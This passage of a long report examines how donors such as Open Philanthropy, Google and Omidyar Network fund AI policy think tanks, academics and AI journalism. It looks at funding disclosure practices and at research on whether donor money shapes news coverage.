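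The emails prove that New America's president saw Open Markets' work as a risk to Google's funding and had told Lynn so a year before the split. Given the dates, the statement on the fine was probably the immediate cause. Neither email contains a request from Google or a threat to withdraw funding, and the claim that Schmidt complained comes from Lynn. Slaughter's explanation could also be partly true, because a manager may find a colleague secretive and also worry that keeping him will lose the organization funding.

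Google may have told the truth about its own part and still have influenced the outcome, because a president who fears losing a large donor can act without being asked. But the funding didn't prevent criticism altogether, since New America had tolerated Lynn's attacks on monopoly for years while taking Google's money. It seems to have made the criticism risky enough that New America eventually had to choose between keeping Lynn and protecting its relationship with Google.

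Lynn's team set up the independent Open Markets Institute. The dispute brought far more attention to the team's argument against Google than the original statement had. Lina Khan, a former member of the team, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021.

### Think tanks that want lighter regulation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington argues that technology drives economic growth and that badly designed rules hinder it. It names Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its supporters. In February 2023 its Center for Data Innovation published Daniel Castro's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, which called on governments to allow AI to do whatever the law allows people to do, and to regulate particular uses, such as lending or medicine, instead of AI as a whole. A bank that rejected borrowers because of their race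 would break the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

ITIF's proposal to leave AI to existing regulators would spare AI developers a good deal of regulation, as one might expect given their support for the think tank. The approach is also defensible on its merits, because a regulator who has supervised banks for years probably knows more about unfair lending than a new AI agency would. It works less well for a model that can help with lending, medicine and computer attacks, because no regulator would be responsible for the model itself.

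The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, appears on Google's published list of policy groups it supports, which doesn't give the amount each group receives. In 2024 R Street's Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would stop states from passing many new AI laws. His main concern was that developers would face 50 different sets of rules. R Street helped put the idea on the agenda, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

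Libertarian donors have funded similar arguments for much longer. The industrialist Charles Koch helped found the Cato Institute in 1977. Cato's technology scholars generally argue that existing law can deal with most harms from AI and that new rules would favor established companies. Some of Open Philanthropy's left-leaning critics also argue that licensing would protect the largest companies, but they want stronger action against those companies, whereas Cato wants the government to do less.

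Technology companies fund think tanks on more than one side of the AI debate. Google, Microsoft and Apple have all supported both ITIF and CSET. In December 2025, a CSET researcher spoke on an ITIF panel about open-source AI. A $100,000 gift is a cheap way for a large company to stay on good terms with people who brief Congress, whatever they recommend.

### From a report to a newspaper or a law

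Few members of the public read think-tank reports. People are more likely to see an analyst quoted in a news story or come across a law that began as a think tank's proposal.

Testifying lets analysts reach legislators and often the press. Alstott and CSET's Murdick appeared before the same Senate subcommittee in September 2023. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, said afterward that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico. His words suggest that he was already worried and that the witnesses gave him reasons and expert support for his concern. In 2025 CSET staff testified before a House subcommittee about protecting AI companies' trade secrets and before a Senate committee about China's acquisition of foreign technology.

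Quotations in news stories reach far more people, though the analyst doesn't control the rest of the story. CSET (2026) lists staff comments in Axios, CNBC, The Wall Street Journal and BBC News in its report on 2025.

Sometimes a think tank provides the story. CSET researchers examined nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards related to AI and identified the suppliers. The Wall Street Journal got the findings first. CSET then held a conference on the report, with the chairman of the House committee on China as the main speaker. Few newsrooms could have assigned Chinese-speaking analysts to read that much material. But the arrangement also let a research center, and indirectly its donors, decide which large investigation was worth doing.

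Think tank analysts control the argument when they write an op-ed. When Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, three CSET analysts wrote in The Hill that it would hurt American innovation and endanger national security. They thought states were already building the AI governance system the country needed. CSET says it doesn't "advocate for policies", though it does publish its researchers' assessments of particular actions. Most newspaper readers will miss that distinction when they see the center's name under an article opposing a measure before Congress.

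Model legislation is the most direct way to influence law, because it gives legislators a text they can quickly adapt and introduce. Its wording may remain in law after people have forgotten who proposed it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings together businesses and mostly Republican state legislators, offers a model "Right to Compute Act". Montana enacted a law of that name in April 2025. It allows the state to restrict people's lawful use of computers only when the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and it requires risk management plans for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

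### What a 2020 study found in universities

Think tanks also rely on academics for authority, and academics themselves receive money from technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first circulated in 2020, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the online biographies of computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto for awards, grants and jobs from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They looked separately at professors who had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or effects on society since 2015.

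| Professors | Total | Funding record known | Direct funding from the companies | Share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla added student fellowships and past jobs, the share of professors with some financial tie rose to 84 percent of those with a known record. Among those who had written about ethics, it was 32 out of 33, or 97 percent. People often repeat the 97 percent figure without mentioning that it includes internships and consulting from any point in a career and leaves out 16 ethics authors whose records were unclear. With those 16 included, 65 percent had a proven tie.

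The study also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in the journals Nature and Science had at least one author with such a tie.

The Abdallas compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence spread that smoking caused cancer, cigarette makers promised in a full-page advertisement to cooperate with health researchers. They then set up a council to fund research. Some of the research was good, but the council avoided proposals that accepted the dangers of smoking and instead looked for other causes of lung cancer, including pet birds. Technology companies likewise increased their funding for research on ethics as public opinion turned against them.

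The Abdallas acknowledged that their comparison of technology companies to tobacco companies was imperfect and partly meant to provoke. Cigarettes kill their users, while most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Lawsuits also forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their intentions. The Abdallas had no such documents from technology companies, so they made no claim about intent and argued that money can bias research even when nobody plans it.

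The study doesn't test that argument, because it records who received money but doesn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Its figures also come from four elite universities, which attract more industry money than most. The companies had funded ethics authors at the same rate as AI researchers in general. That looks more like broad funding of AI research than an effort to single out potential critics, though a company could still gain influence over ethics without intending to.

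Google has also cited funding as a reason to doubt its critics. After a watchdog group criticized the company's payments to academics in 2017, Google questioned the group's work because it was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google.

### Did the donors buy conclusions or choose people who held them?

In most of these cases the donor chose people whose views were already known. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it trusted Matheny partly because he already cared about the risks of new technology. Cato's distrust of regulators did not come from its donors. Thierer published a book called *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014, ten years before proposing the moratorium at R Street.

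A policy position that follows a grant is not necessarily a result of it. Politico noted that Open Philanthropy funded Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security in 2020, and that he later argued for licensing advanced AI. Scharre had already published a book about the dangers of autonomous weapons in 2018, and hardly anyone was discussing licenses for AI models in 2020. The center said that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

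Funding researchers who already agree with the donor is more honest than paying researchers to change their minds, but it can still distort a debate. Suppose that 20 equally able researchers study AI regulation and ten of them favor licensing. A donor who also favors it pays eight of those ten to work on it full time, while the other 12 fit the subject around their teaching. Nobody has changed their mind, but an aide or reporter who needs an expert by the afternoon will mostly hear from supporters of licensing and may conclude that most of the field supports it.

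A second donor with opposite views can partly correct this, as Google and the Koch network do for Open Philanthropy. But it won't help researchers whose conclusions appeal to no rich donor. Someone who thought AI needed a large public agency to regulate it, but that talk of extinction was mistaken, had few places to apply in 2019. Humanity AI has since made that search easier.

The best evidence that money bought influence would be a researcher or institution that changed position after receiving it, or that kept silent to avoid losing it. CSET's work on competition with China suggests that its staff were free to reach their own conclusions. At New America, Slaughter's emails show that Lynn's team was under pressure over money, and Lynn refused to give in. If colleagues responded to the same pressure by dropping a critical paper, the public would probably not know, because there would have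 been no statement to delete and no dispute for the Times to report.

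## What was disclosed, and to whom

Most of the funding in these cases is on public record. A researcher can find Coefficient Giving's grants to Tarbell, Omidyar Network's list of residents and CSET's donors in an afternoon. Most people see only an article or a report, and they seldom learn from it who paid. The table compares the cases at each point where someone could have disclosed the funding to them. "Not established" means that public sources do not settle the question.

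| Funder and recipient | Public grant record | Recipient names funder | Note on the work itself | Funder's AI shares disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, to Tarbell's fellows | Yes | Yes | Varies by newsroom; NBC News added one late | Not on Time's author page |
| Coefficient Giving, to Transformer | Yes, within Tarbell's grants | Yes | Promised for stories about funders | Not in its ethics policy |
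| Omidyar Network, to Jasmine Sun | Residency announced, usual rate advertised | Not established | None on the Times essay, according to ZeroHedge | By Omidyar in 2024, but not with the essay |
| Omidyar Network, to The Guardian | Not established | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a later note, without the size |
| Ford, Omidyar Network and others, to the Pulitzer Center | Partly | Yes | The Markup's note names only the center | By the foundations in 2024; not established for the center |
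| OpenAI and Microsoft, to ProPublica through Lenfest | Program total announced | Yes | Not established | Funders are themselves AI companies |
| OpenAI, to Axios | Announced, amount not established | Yes | Yes, on a story about OpenAI | Funder is itself an AI company |
| Open Philanthropy, to Horizon | Yes, but over half of Horizon's money has no named source | Not established | Not established | Not established |
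| Open Philanthropy, to CSET | Yes | Yes, in ranges | Not established | Not established |
| Open Philanthropy, to RAND | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google, to ITIF | Not established | Yes | Not established | Funder is itself an AI company |
| Sponsors of Urban Legend's campaigns, to creators on X | Not established | Not established | Missing from most posts | Not established |

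Grants to nonprofits usually leave a public trace, and most recipients name their donors. Newsrooms differ on whether they add a note to the article itself, and hardly anyone mentions that a donor owns shares in an AI company. The Guardian eventually did. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news nonprofit, the paper launched a series without mentioning that its donor, Omidyar Network, owned Anthropic shares, and added a note later. The Daily Caller complained that the note left out the size of the investment. Omidyar had paid only $1.5 million, so including the figure would have helped The Guardian.

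Organizations that ask others for this kind of openness don't always practice it. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) criticizes The Washington Post for running editorials in favor of data centers, often without clearly disclosing that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's largest shareholder. The article does not mention that Ford and Omidyar Network, which fund the center's AI program, bought shares in Anthropic. The Post's case is more serious, because Bezos owns the newspaper outright and has far more money at stake. But the center's article was about technology money in journalism, and it could have disclosed its funders' shares in one sentence.

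### What the professional codes require

The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) holds its 500 member newsrooms to some of the most detailed rules on donations in American journalism. In its *Membership Standards*, INN asks members to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and to limit anonymous gifts to about 15 percent of revenue. It recommends using anonymous gifts only for general support, which keeps unnamed donors from choosing subjects. Members must also post a policy on editorial independence, and INN expects them to write it into grant agreements so that donors accept that they have no say in what the newsroom covers or how.

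INN is skeptical of firewalls because the public cannot tell whether they block influence. It would rather publish donors' names and let people decide for themselves. Cillian Crosson answered the NBC complaint mainly by saying that Tarbell has a strict firewall. He may well be right, but by INN's reasoning readers have no way to verify that.

The standards are weaker for individual stories. INN looks for a note at the bottom of an article when one of the outlet's directors, executives or journalists has a business or personal interest in the subject. It has no such rule for donors. A member could take $1 million from a foundation, list the foundation on a donor page and report on it without mentioning the gift in the article.

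INN's members generally follow the Society of Professional Journalists' voluntary ethics code, under which journalists should avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest and disclose those they cannot avoid.

Many of Tarbell's hosts are commercial companies outside INN, and such companies are less likely to have written rules on disclosure. In a 2023 survey reported by CJR, 68 percent of 293 nonprofit news operations had a written policy on disclosing funders. Among 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants, 72 percent had no such policy. Tarbell asks its partners to disclose its support, but if an editor forgets the request, a newsroom without a policy has no rule of its own that requires disclosure.

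Organizations also differ on how large a gift must be before they name the donor. The Texas Tribune names donors starting at $1,000, INN at $5,000, and the journalism institute Poynter at $50,000. Tarbell refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its page on Every.org. The largest AI grants exceed all of these thresholds, so the differences hardly affect them.

A more serious problem is that a listed donor may be passing on someone else's money. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a Tarbell donor but does not list Jaan Tallinn, whose money passes through that fund, according to Manifund. A reader who knew that Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic could read the whole list and miss his connection to Tarbell.

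### Tax filings, testimony and trackers

American tax law requires a private foundation to file a public return that lists its grants and investments. A public charity such as Tarbell reports its large donors to the tax authorities but may remove their names from the public copy of its return. A company that gives directly, as OpenAI does, need not publish a list of its gifts.

The returns also arrive late. They are due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and an automatic extension adds six months. A foundation that made a grant in January 2024 could wait until November 2025 to report it. The Future of Life Institute gave to Tarbell in 2024, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, but when the Washington Examiner looked in late 2025, the institute's latest available return covered only 2023. The Examiner learned about the gift from Tarbell, which had voluntarily reported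 receiving between $100,000 and $1 million.

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires nongovernmental witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. It doesn't cover grants from American foundations or companies. A RAND analyst testifying about AI would have to report a relevant Pentagon contract but not a grant from Open Philanthropy. The rule also covers only organizations that the witness represents, so an analyst who testifies in a personal capacity can leave out an employer's funding. The Senate, where RAND's Alstott and CSET's Murdick testified, has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees.

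The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, says it is uncommon for think tank witnesses to volunteer potential conflicts of interest, or for journalists to mention them when interviewing think tank analysts. According to The Truth International, Quincy rated the 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks and found that nine were fully transparent about their donors, 23 were partly transparent and 18 revealed nothing.

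Quincy's Think Tank Funding Tracker, updated in March 2026, covers money since 2019 from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It shows that RAND received at least $18.5 million from foreign governments. It does not cover foundations, so it does not track the $42 million in recorded gifts from Open Philanthropy. Manifund's database covers grants for AI safety, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* introduces a searchable database of groups that large technology companies fund. A congressional aide checking one AI expert's backers would have to search all three, and would still not find the people behind donor-advised funds.

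### Fox News and the Tarbell fellows

On August 4, 2026, Fox News reported that some newsrooms with Tarbell fellows were covering OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude without disclosing who paid the reporters. In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, Briceno (2026) named Time and The Verge. He objected in particular that they did not tell readers that an investor in Anthropic backed Tarbell.

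That complaint combines two omissions, since an outlet can fail to say that Tarbell pays a reporter, or name Tarbell but not the investor. By early September, Time's biography of one fellow, *Tharin Pillay*, described him as "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship" but did not mention Tarbell's donors or their shares. Fox's criticism was therefore still accurate about the investor a month later, but not about Tarbell's support, though Time may have added the line after Fox published.

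The biography does little to inform someone who reads only the articles. In March 2026 Pillay wrote about why AI models develop personalities, using Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. Unless that article has its own disclosure note, a reader would have to click on his name to learn about Tarbell, look up Tarbell to learn about Coefficient Giving, and then search the business press to learn about the Anthropic stake.

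Other outlets use similarly brief wording. The Information's *Rocket Drew* calls its reporter "a Tarbell Fellow" and says that he used to work at MATS, a mentorship program for AI safety researchers. The previous job gives readers some of his background, but "fellow" sounds more like an honor than a salary. When The Verge hired Robert Hart in 2025, *Hart now covering AI for The Verge* (Roush, 2025), a notice on a trade site, said that a Tarbell senior fellowship supported his work. The notice disclosed the arrangement to people in the business rather than to The Verge's readers.

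Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, is more open than most of these hosts. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and promises a disclosure whenever Transformer reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It also discloses the editors' view that AI could pose risks to society as a whole. Staff may not own individual shares in companies they cover. The policy does not mention Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic.

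### Following the money to one article

Suppose a Tarbell fellow at a magazine reports that OpenAI skipped a safety test. The money behind the article might travel like this:

1. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who put a large stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money.
2. Coefficient Giving supplies 89 percent of Tarbell's recorded funding.
3. Tarbell pays the fellow $100,000, of which about $89,000 comes from Coefficient Giving if the fellow's salary draws on all donors in proportion.
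4. The magazine publishes an article that could damage Anthropic's best-known rival.

Each organization in the chain has disclosed its own part. The foundation announces its grants, Tarbell lists its donors, and the magazine's biography of the reporter mentions Tarbell. But the reader still doesn't know that the main donors have money in a competitor of the company under investigation.

The magazine should disclose this in the article, because that is the only page the reader is sure to see. But its editors may not know about the shares, and few will research a donor's investments before publishing a story. Tarbell knows its donors and its hosts, so it is the best placed to help. It could write a sentence for each host to print, and update it when the donors or their holdings change. For example:

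> The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays this reporter, mostly with money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors have a stake, through a nonprofit, in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

A story about software that reads X-rays would need only the first part of the sentence, about who pays the reporter, but stories about Anthropic, its competitors or laws that would affect them should carry the whole sentence.

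The magazine may also have interests to declare. Time and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, both signed licensing deals with OpenAI in 2024. If either published this story, a note that mentioned only Tarbell would disclose money connected to Anthropic but not money from OpenAI. Axios's note about OpenAI covers both kinds of payment.

Freelancers need a different arrangement, because the editor may not know that a funder exists. Jasmine Sun's residency had ended before the disputed Times essay appeared, so it is arguable whether it still needed to be disclosed. Under a simple rule, writers would tell the editor about anyone who paid for any part of the reporting, however long ago, and the editor would decide what to disclose in print.

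### How readers respond to disclosure

Newsrooms may hesitate to add such notes because readers could trust the article less. Research in medicine suggests this fear is reasonable. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in the funding they disclosed. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had. They rated company-funded trials lower even when the methods were rigorous.

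If newspaper readers behave like those doctors, a disclosure note will make them trust even a careful article somewhat less than they should, while they go on trusting careless articles that have no note. Honest newsrooms would then be at a disadvantage to less open competitors, which is a good argument for applying the same disclosure rule to every newsroom.

Disclosure can also fail to make people cautious enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and did worse than guessers who hadn't been told about the conflict.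 A reporter with an editor and a fact-checker has less freedom to exaggerate than an adviser in an experiment, but a funder or newsroom could also come to treat disclosure as permission.

Poynter (2024) describes focus groups on how newsrooms should label their use of AI, a different subject that raises similar questions. Participants felt strongly that newsrooms should disclose that use, mainly because they did not want to be deceived, but disagreed about how much detail to give. Some worried about "labeling fatigue". Some also doubted that newsrooms would follow their own rules, and the late additions at NBC and The Guardian give some reason for that doubt.

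Evidence from doctors and focus groups can only suggest how readers would react to a note disclosing funding from Tarbell or Omidyar. A newsroom could find out by showing the note to a random half of an article's readers and asking all of them how much they trusted the article. Even if the note lowered trust, the newsroom should keep it when the conflict of interest is real, because it is meant to help readers judge the article.

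### Whether some money should be refused

INN comes close to holding that disclosure is enough. On this view, people who know who paid can make up their own minds, and the newsroom can afford reporting it would otherwise drop. This suits AI journalism fairly well, because people rich enough to fund it usually have opinions about AI, shares in AI companies, or both. A newsroom that turned them all away would have fewer AI reporters and would still depend on advertisers or licensing deals.

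But a disclosure note covers only the article it appears on, and doesn't show which stories went unwritten because no donor wanted them. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a newsletter article hostile to Tarbell, complains that the center puts "hand-picked, salary-funded reporters" into the country's most influential newsrooms. Whoever picks the reporters has some influence over what gets covered, even if every article carries a note. The same is true of Omidyar and the Pulitzer Center. Funders could make this influence easier to see by listing everything they support and the subjects of the proposals they reject.

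Some organizations refuse certain donors. The Texas Tribune turned down $50,000 because the donor wanted to remain anonymous, CJR reports. The Badger Project, a small investigative newsroom in Wisconsin, rejects gifts that could create a conflict of interest. Its *Guiding principles for our nonprofit newsroom* also commit it to reviewing any money for a particular beat, especially when the funder has an interest in related policy. Under that policy, The Badger Project would at least question Tarbell and the Pulitzer Center before accepting their grants. PBS goes further by considering whether a significant number of reasonable viewers would conclude that a funder had influenced the program, "whether or not their conclusions are justified".

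PBS's test protects a broadcaster's reputation, but it gives critics a lot of power, because a loud enough campaign could make almost any grant look suspicious. Refusing a whole class of donors also has limits. The AI Now Institute takes no money from companies, including technology companies, but it has accepted $500,000 from Humanity AI, whose members include two foundations that bought Anthropic shares. The grant doesn't break the institute's promise, but it does connect the institute indirectly to the industry it investigates.

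A better reason to refuse a grant is that the donor has a direct interest in the work it would fund. A newsroom should not let OpenAI pay for an investigation of Anthropic, or let Coefficient Giving pay for a review of its own grants, even with a prominent disclosure note. It should also refuse donors who insist on anonymity or on reading drafts. The Future of Life Institute's gift to Tarbell was much further removed from NBC's story, since it was a tiny part of Tarbell's funding and did not pay for that story specifically. A note was enough there, provided that NBC published it with the story. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting such fellows at all. His advice is strongest for a small newsroom whose only AI reporter is paid by Tarbell, because it has nobody else to assign when a story involves one of Tarbell's donors.

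## Does donor money change what newsrooms cover?

A disclosure note identifies who paid for an article, but doesn't show whether the article would have appeared without the money. Most researchers who have studied donors' influence on news have asked journalists and donors about it. Their answers suggest that donors rarely interfere with stories but do affect which subjects newsrooms cover. Fewer researchers have measured the coverage itself, and the main counts of AI stories don't record who paid the reporters.

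### What journalists and donors say

Foreign reporting is expensive and attracts little advertising, so nonprofit outlets that specialize in it depend heavily on foundations. Any effect of donor money should be easy to see at these outlets. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) draws on 74 interviews from 2017: ten with foundations, nine with intermediaries, and 55 with people at 13 nonprofit news outlets. The foundations included Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, and the intermediaries included the Pulitzer Center. Several of the organizations interviewed now pay for AI reporting.

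The foundations said they tried hard not to influence stories. They rarely advertised what they wanted to fund, because newsrooms would rush to propose it. Instead, donors and editors met at conferences and then talked privately, in one case for almost three years. They talked until they found a subject both wanted covered, which let the editors say they had wanted to do the work anyway.

Most AI programs, including those of Tarbell, the Pulitzer Center and Omidyar Network, instead publish open calls that describe the subjects they favor. This is fairer to reporters who know nobody at a foundation, and it lets outsiders see what the donors want. But if the foundations in the study were right about how newsrooms respond, open calls are also more likely to change what people propose.

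Scott and colleagues found that the money affected journalism even though the donors did not interfere directly. Most foundations paid for coverage of a theme, such as global health, and seldom for a newsroom's general costs. This let editors choose their own stories within the theme while giving the foundation a specific result to show its board. Newsrooms therefore tended to interpret events in terms of the themes they had money for and to give other themes less space. Human trafficking, land rights and global health attracted plenty of support, while human rights and press freedom attracted less.

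The foundations also wanted evidence that stories had consequences, which encouraged journalists to think about outcomes. Outlets chose longer, explanatory pieces on neglected subjects over breaking news. The Pulitzer Center's director said it looked for projects that would still be useful in two to four years. The center now goes further by requiring impact plans from its AI fellows.

Raising money took up a lot of staff time, and some journalists hated it. The editor of Humanosphere, a site that closed in 2017, admitted to being "temperamentally unsuited" to sales. Donors can therefore change the news by affecting which outlets survive, even if no surviving outlet changes its coverage to please them.

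Scott and colleagues based these findings on what people said about their work and did not analyze the stories. They spoke to most people at around one point in time, so they could not track how anyone's ideas had changed. They expect weaker effects in parts of journalism that depend less on foundations. Bloomberg, for instance, could easily do without a Tarbell fellow.

### How common is pressure from donors?

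Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues (2023), in *Journalism and Philanthropy*, surveyed 129 funders of American journalism, 293 nonprofit news organizations and 164 for-profit ones. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran the survey with Media Impact Funders, a network of media donors, and the Lenfest Institute. Both partners helped pay for it, as did MacArthur and Arnold Ventures, so donors were funding a study of donors. It nevertheless contains some uncomfortable results:

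| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Gave grants for projects in the previous year | 77% |
| Funders | Gave unrestricted grants in the previous year | 57% |
| Funders | Paid for news on issues where they also tried to change policy or public behavior | 57% |
| Nonprofit newsrooms | Funders never saw stories before publication | 92% |
| Nonprofit newsrooms | Never considered funders' interests in coverage decisions | 75% |
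| Nonprofit newsrooms | Had increased coverage of issues that interested a funder | 19% |
| Nonprofit newsrooms | Had at times avoided issues because of a funder's other activities | 1% |

Editors have little reason to exaggerate donors' influence on them, so the true share that increased coverage is probably above 19 percent. Some of that increase is expected, because a grant for a subject is meant to produce more coverage of it. The 1 percent figure is less reliable, because an editor who drops an idea early may not remember doing so or admit it in a survey.

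Thirty-six percent of the nonprofit newsrooms said a foundation had offered to pay for a particular investigation or series. Of these, 69 percent accepted, and about two-thirds of those said the project was already on their list. So roughly 8 percent of all the nonprofit newsrooms took money for a specific project they had not already planned. These projects are the survey's clearest cases of donors changing what a newsroom did, though many of them may have been excellent.

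Such requests seem to have become less common. In a 2015 survey, 61 percent of funders said they had paid for investigations into specific problems, according to the American Press Institute's *How specific are funders about the content they want to finance?* In 2023, 42 percent said they had funded a particular investigation or series, though the two surveys may have reached different kinds of funders.

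Donors can also influence how journalists work. One journalist recalled how foundations had promoted new ways of engaging with audiences, and told researchers that "when money is offered, we listen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

### Studies that look at the stories

Researchers have to read news coverage to find out whether donor money changes it. In 2010 the media scholar Harry Browne wrote that nobody had yet comprehensively analyzed the work of foundation-funded journalists, and he warned against judging it by anecdote (cited in Scott, Wright and Bunce, *The Future of IRIN*). In 2019, Scott and colleagues still knew of no comprehensive analysis to support the claim that project grants distract reporters from deeper social problems.

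They had by then studied one newsroom closely themselves. IRIN, a news service that covers humanitarian crises, lost its United Nations funding and moved to a private foundation run by a Malaysian billionaire. Scott, Bunce and Wright (2017), in *Donor Power and the News*, followed the change through interviews, observation in the newsroom and an analysis of its articles. The research ran from November 2014 to November 2015, according to Eilenberg, in *How does donor funding influence humanitarian journalism?*

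IRIN's output, intended audience and idea of public service all changed. But *Donor Power and the News* concludes that the donors' power worked "entirely indirectly" and always together with the journalists' own professional values. The study provides better evidence than interviews alone because the researchers could check what people said against what IRIN published. Still, it covers a single newsroom that swapped one donor for another. Some of the changes may have come from leaving the United Nations, and others might have happened under any owner.

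Other recent research counts grants, whose effects are harder to measure. *Philanthropy-supported journalism in Europe*, a 2025 analysis of donations to Spanish and British media between 2009 and 2024, finds that American foundations dominate this funding. The analysis can show which subjects donors prefer, but not whether editors would have covered those subjects without donor money. A literature review by Lincoln (2025) still describes the research on journalism philanthropy as limited.

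### Which AI harms make the news

The best counts of AI news were not designed to detect donors' influence, but they do show what ordinary coverage looks like. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to pick out articles that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. It found 16,312 such articles, many of which reported several harms:

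| Kind of harm | Share of articles about harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including overreliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including human extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

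Existential danger appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of the collection. It was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent of articles about harm, and least common in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

These figures are approximate because the model often chose a different category than human readers did. Across all categories, agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table includes only the six categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the examples that people had found. The ranking of the largest categories is probably reliable, but a difference of two percentage points between left and right could easily be an error.

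The same researchers' six-country study used broader categories, and the model sorted them much more accurately, with a score of 0.90. Because the two studies cover the same period and collected articles in much the same way, their agreement does not count as independent confirmation. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that 44.6 percent of South African articles about AI harm mentioned socioeconomic or environmental damage, compared with 37.3 percent in the United States and 25.1 percent in Israel. The American articles also differed by the outlet's politics:

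| Harm mentioned in US articles about AI harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental damage | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, and many of their stories were about chatbots that seemed biased against conservatives or Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected Black applicants and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. A test for donor influence that counted "discrimination" stories would combine the two kinds, although few donors would want to pay for both.

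Popular Brazilian news outlets wrote more about using AI at work and about AI products than about AI's effects on society. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) used software to group 3,560 articles, published by 13 outlets between July 2023 and February 2024, by the words they shared. They then read the most typical articles in each group. The largest group, with 1,089 articles, was about using AI at work, and another 632 articles covered new products or explained how to use them. Another 927 articles, or 26 percent, dealt mainly with AI's effects on society, such as deepfakes and elections. Job losses came up in the articles about work but did not dominate them.

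Donors who want more labor coverage could point to that result and to *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025), which compared a survey of 252 American artists with 125 news stories, podcasts, court filings and other documents about AI and art. Nearly all the artists' views fell within two of the 20 topics in those documents, while much of the public discussion was about other topics. That is partly because the survey asked artists only about matters such as ownership and pay. A more telling result is that only 41 percent of the artists saw AI as simply a threat or simply a good thing, the two positions that press coverage tends to offer them.

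### What changed after ChatGPT

For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics read the pieces and judged that 31 mainly argued about near-term risks, 11 mainly argued about long-term or existential risks, and risk was not central to the other 32. All three groups grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the near-term group grew much faster than the long-term one.

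Academics wrote more of these pieces than any other group, and no politician or campaign group wrote one about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. In a small country, one professor can supply a large part of the debate about extinction, so it is risky to infer a funding campaign from a rise in such articles.

Bruinsma and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dennis Nguyen, which found that 47 percent of articles focused on AI explicitly discussed risks, but that such mentions declined around 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The later increase came at about the time AI became more capable and much more familiar.

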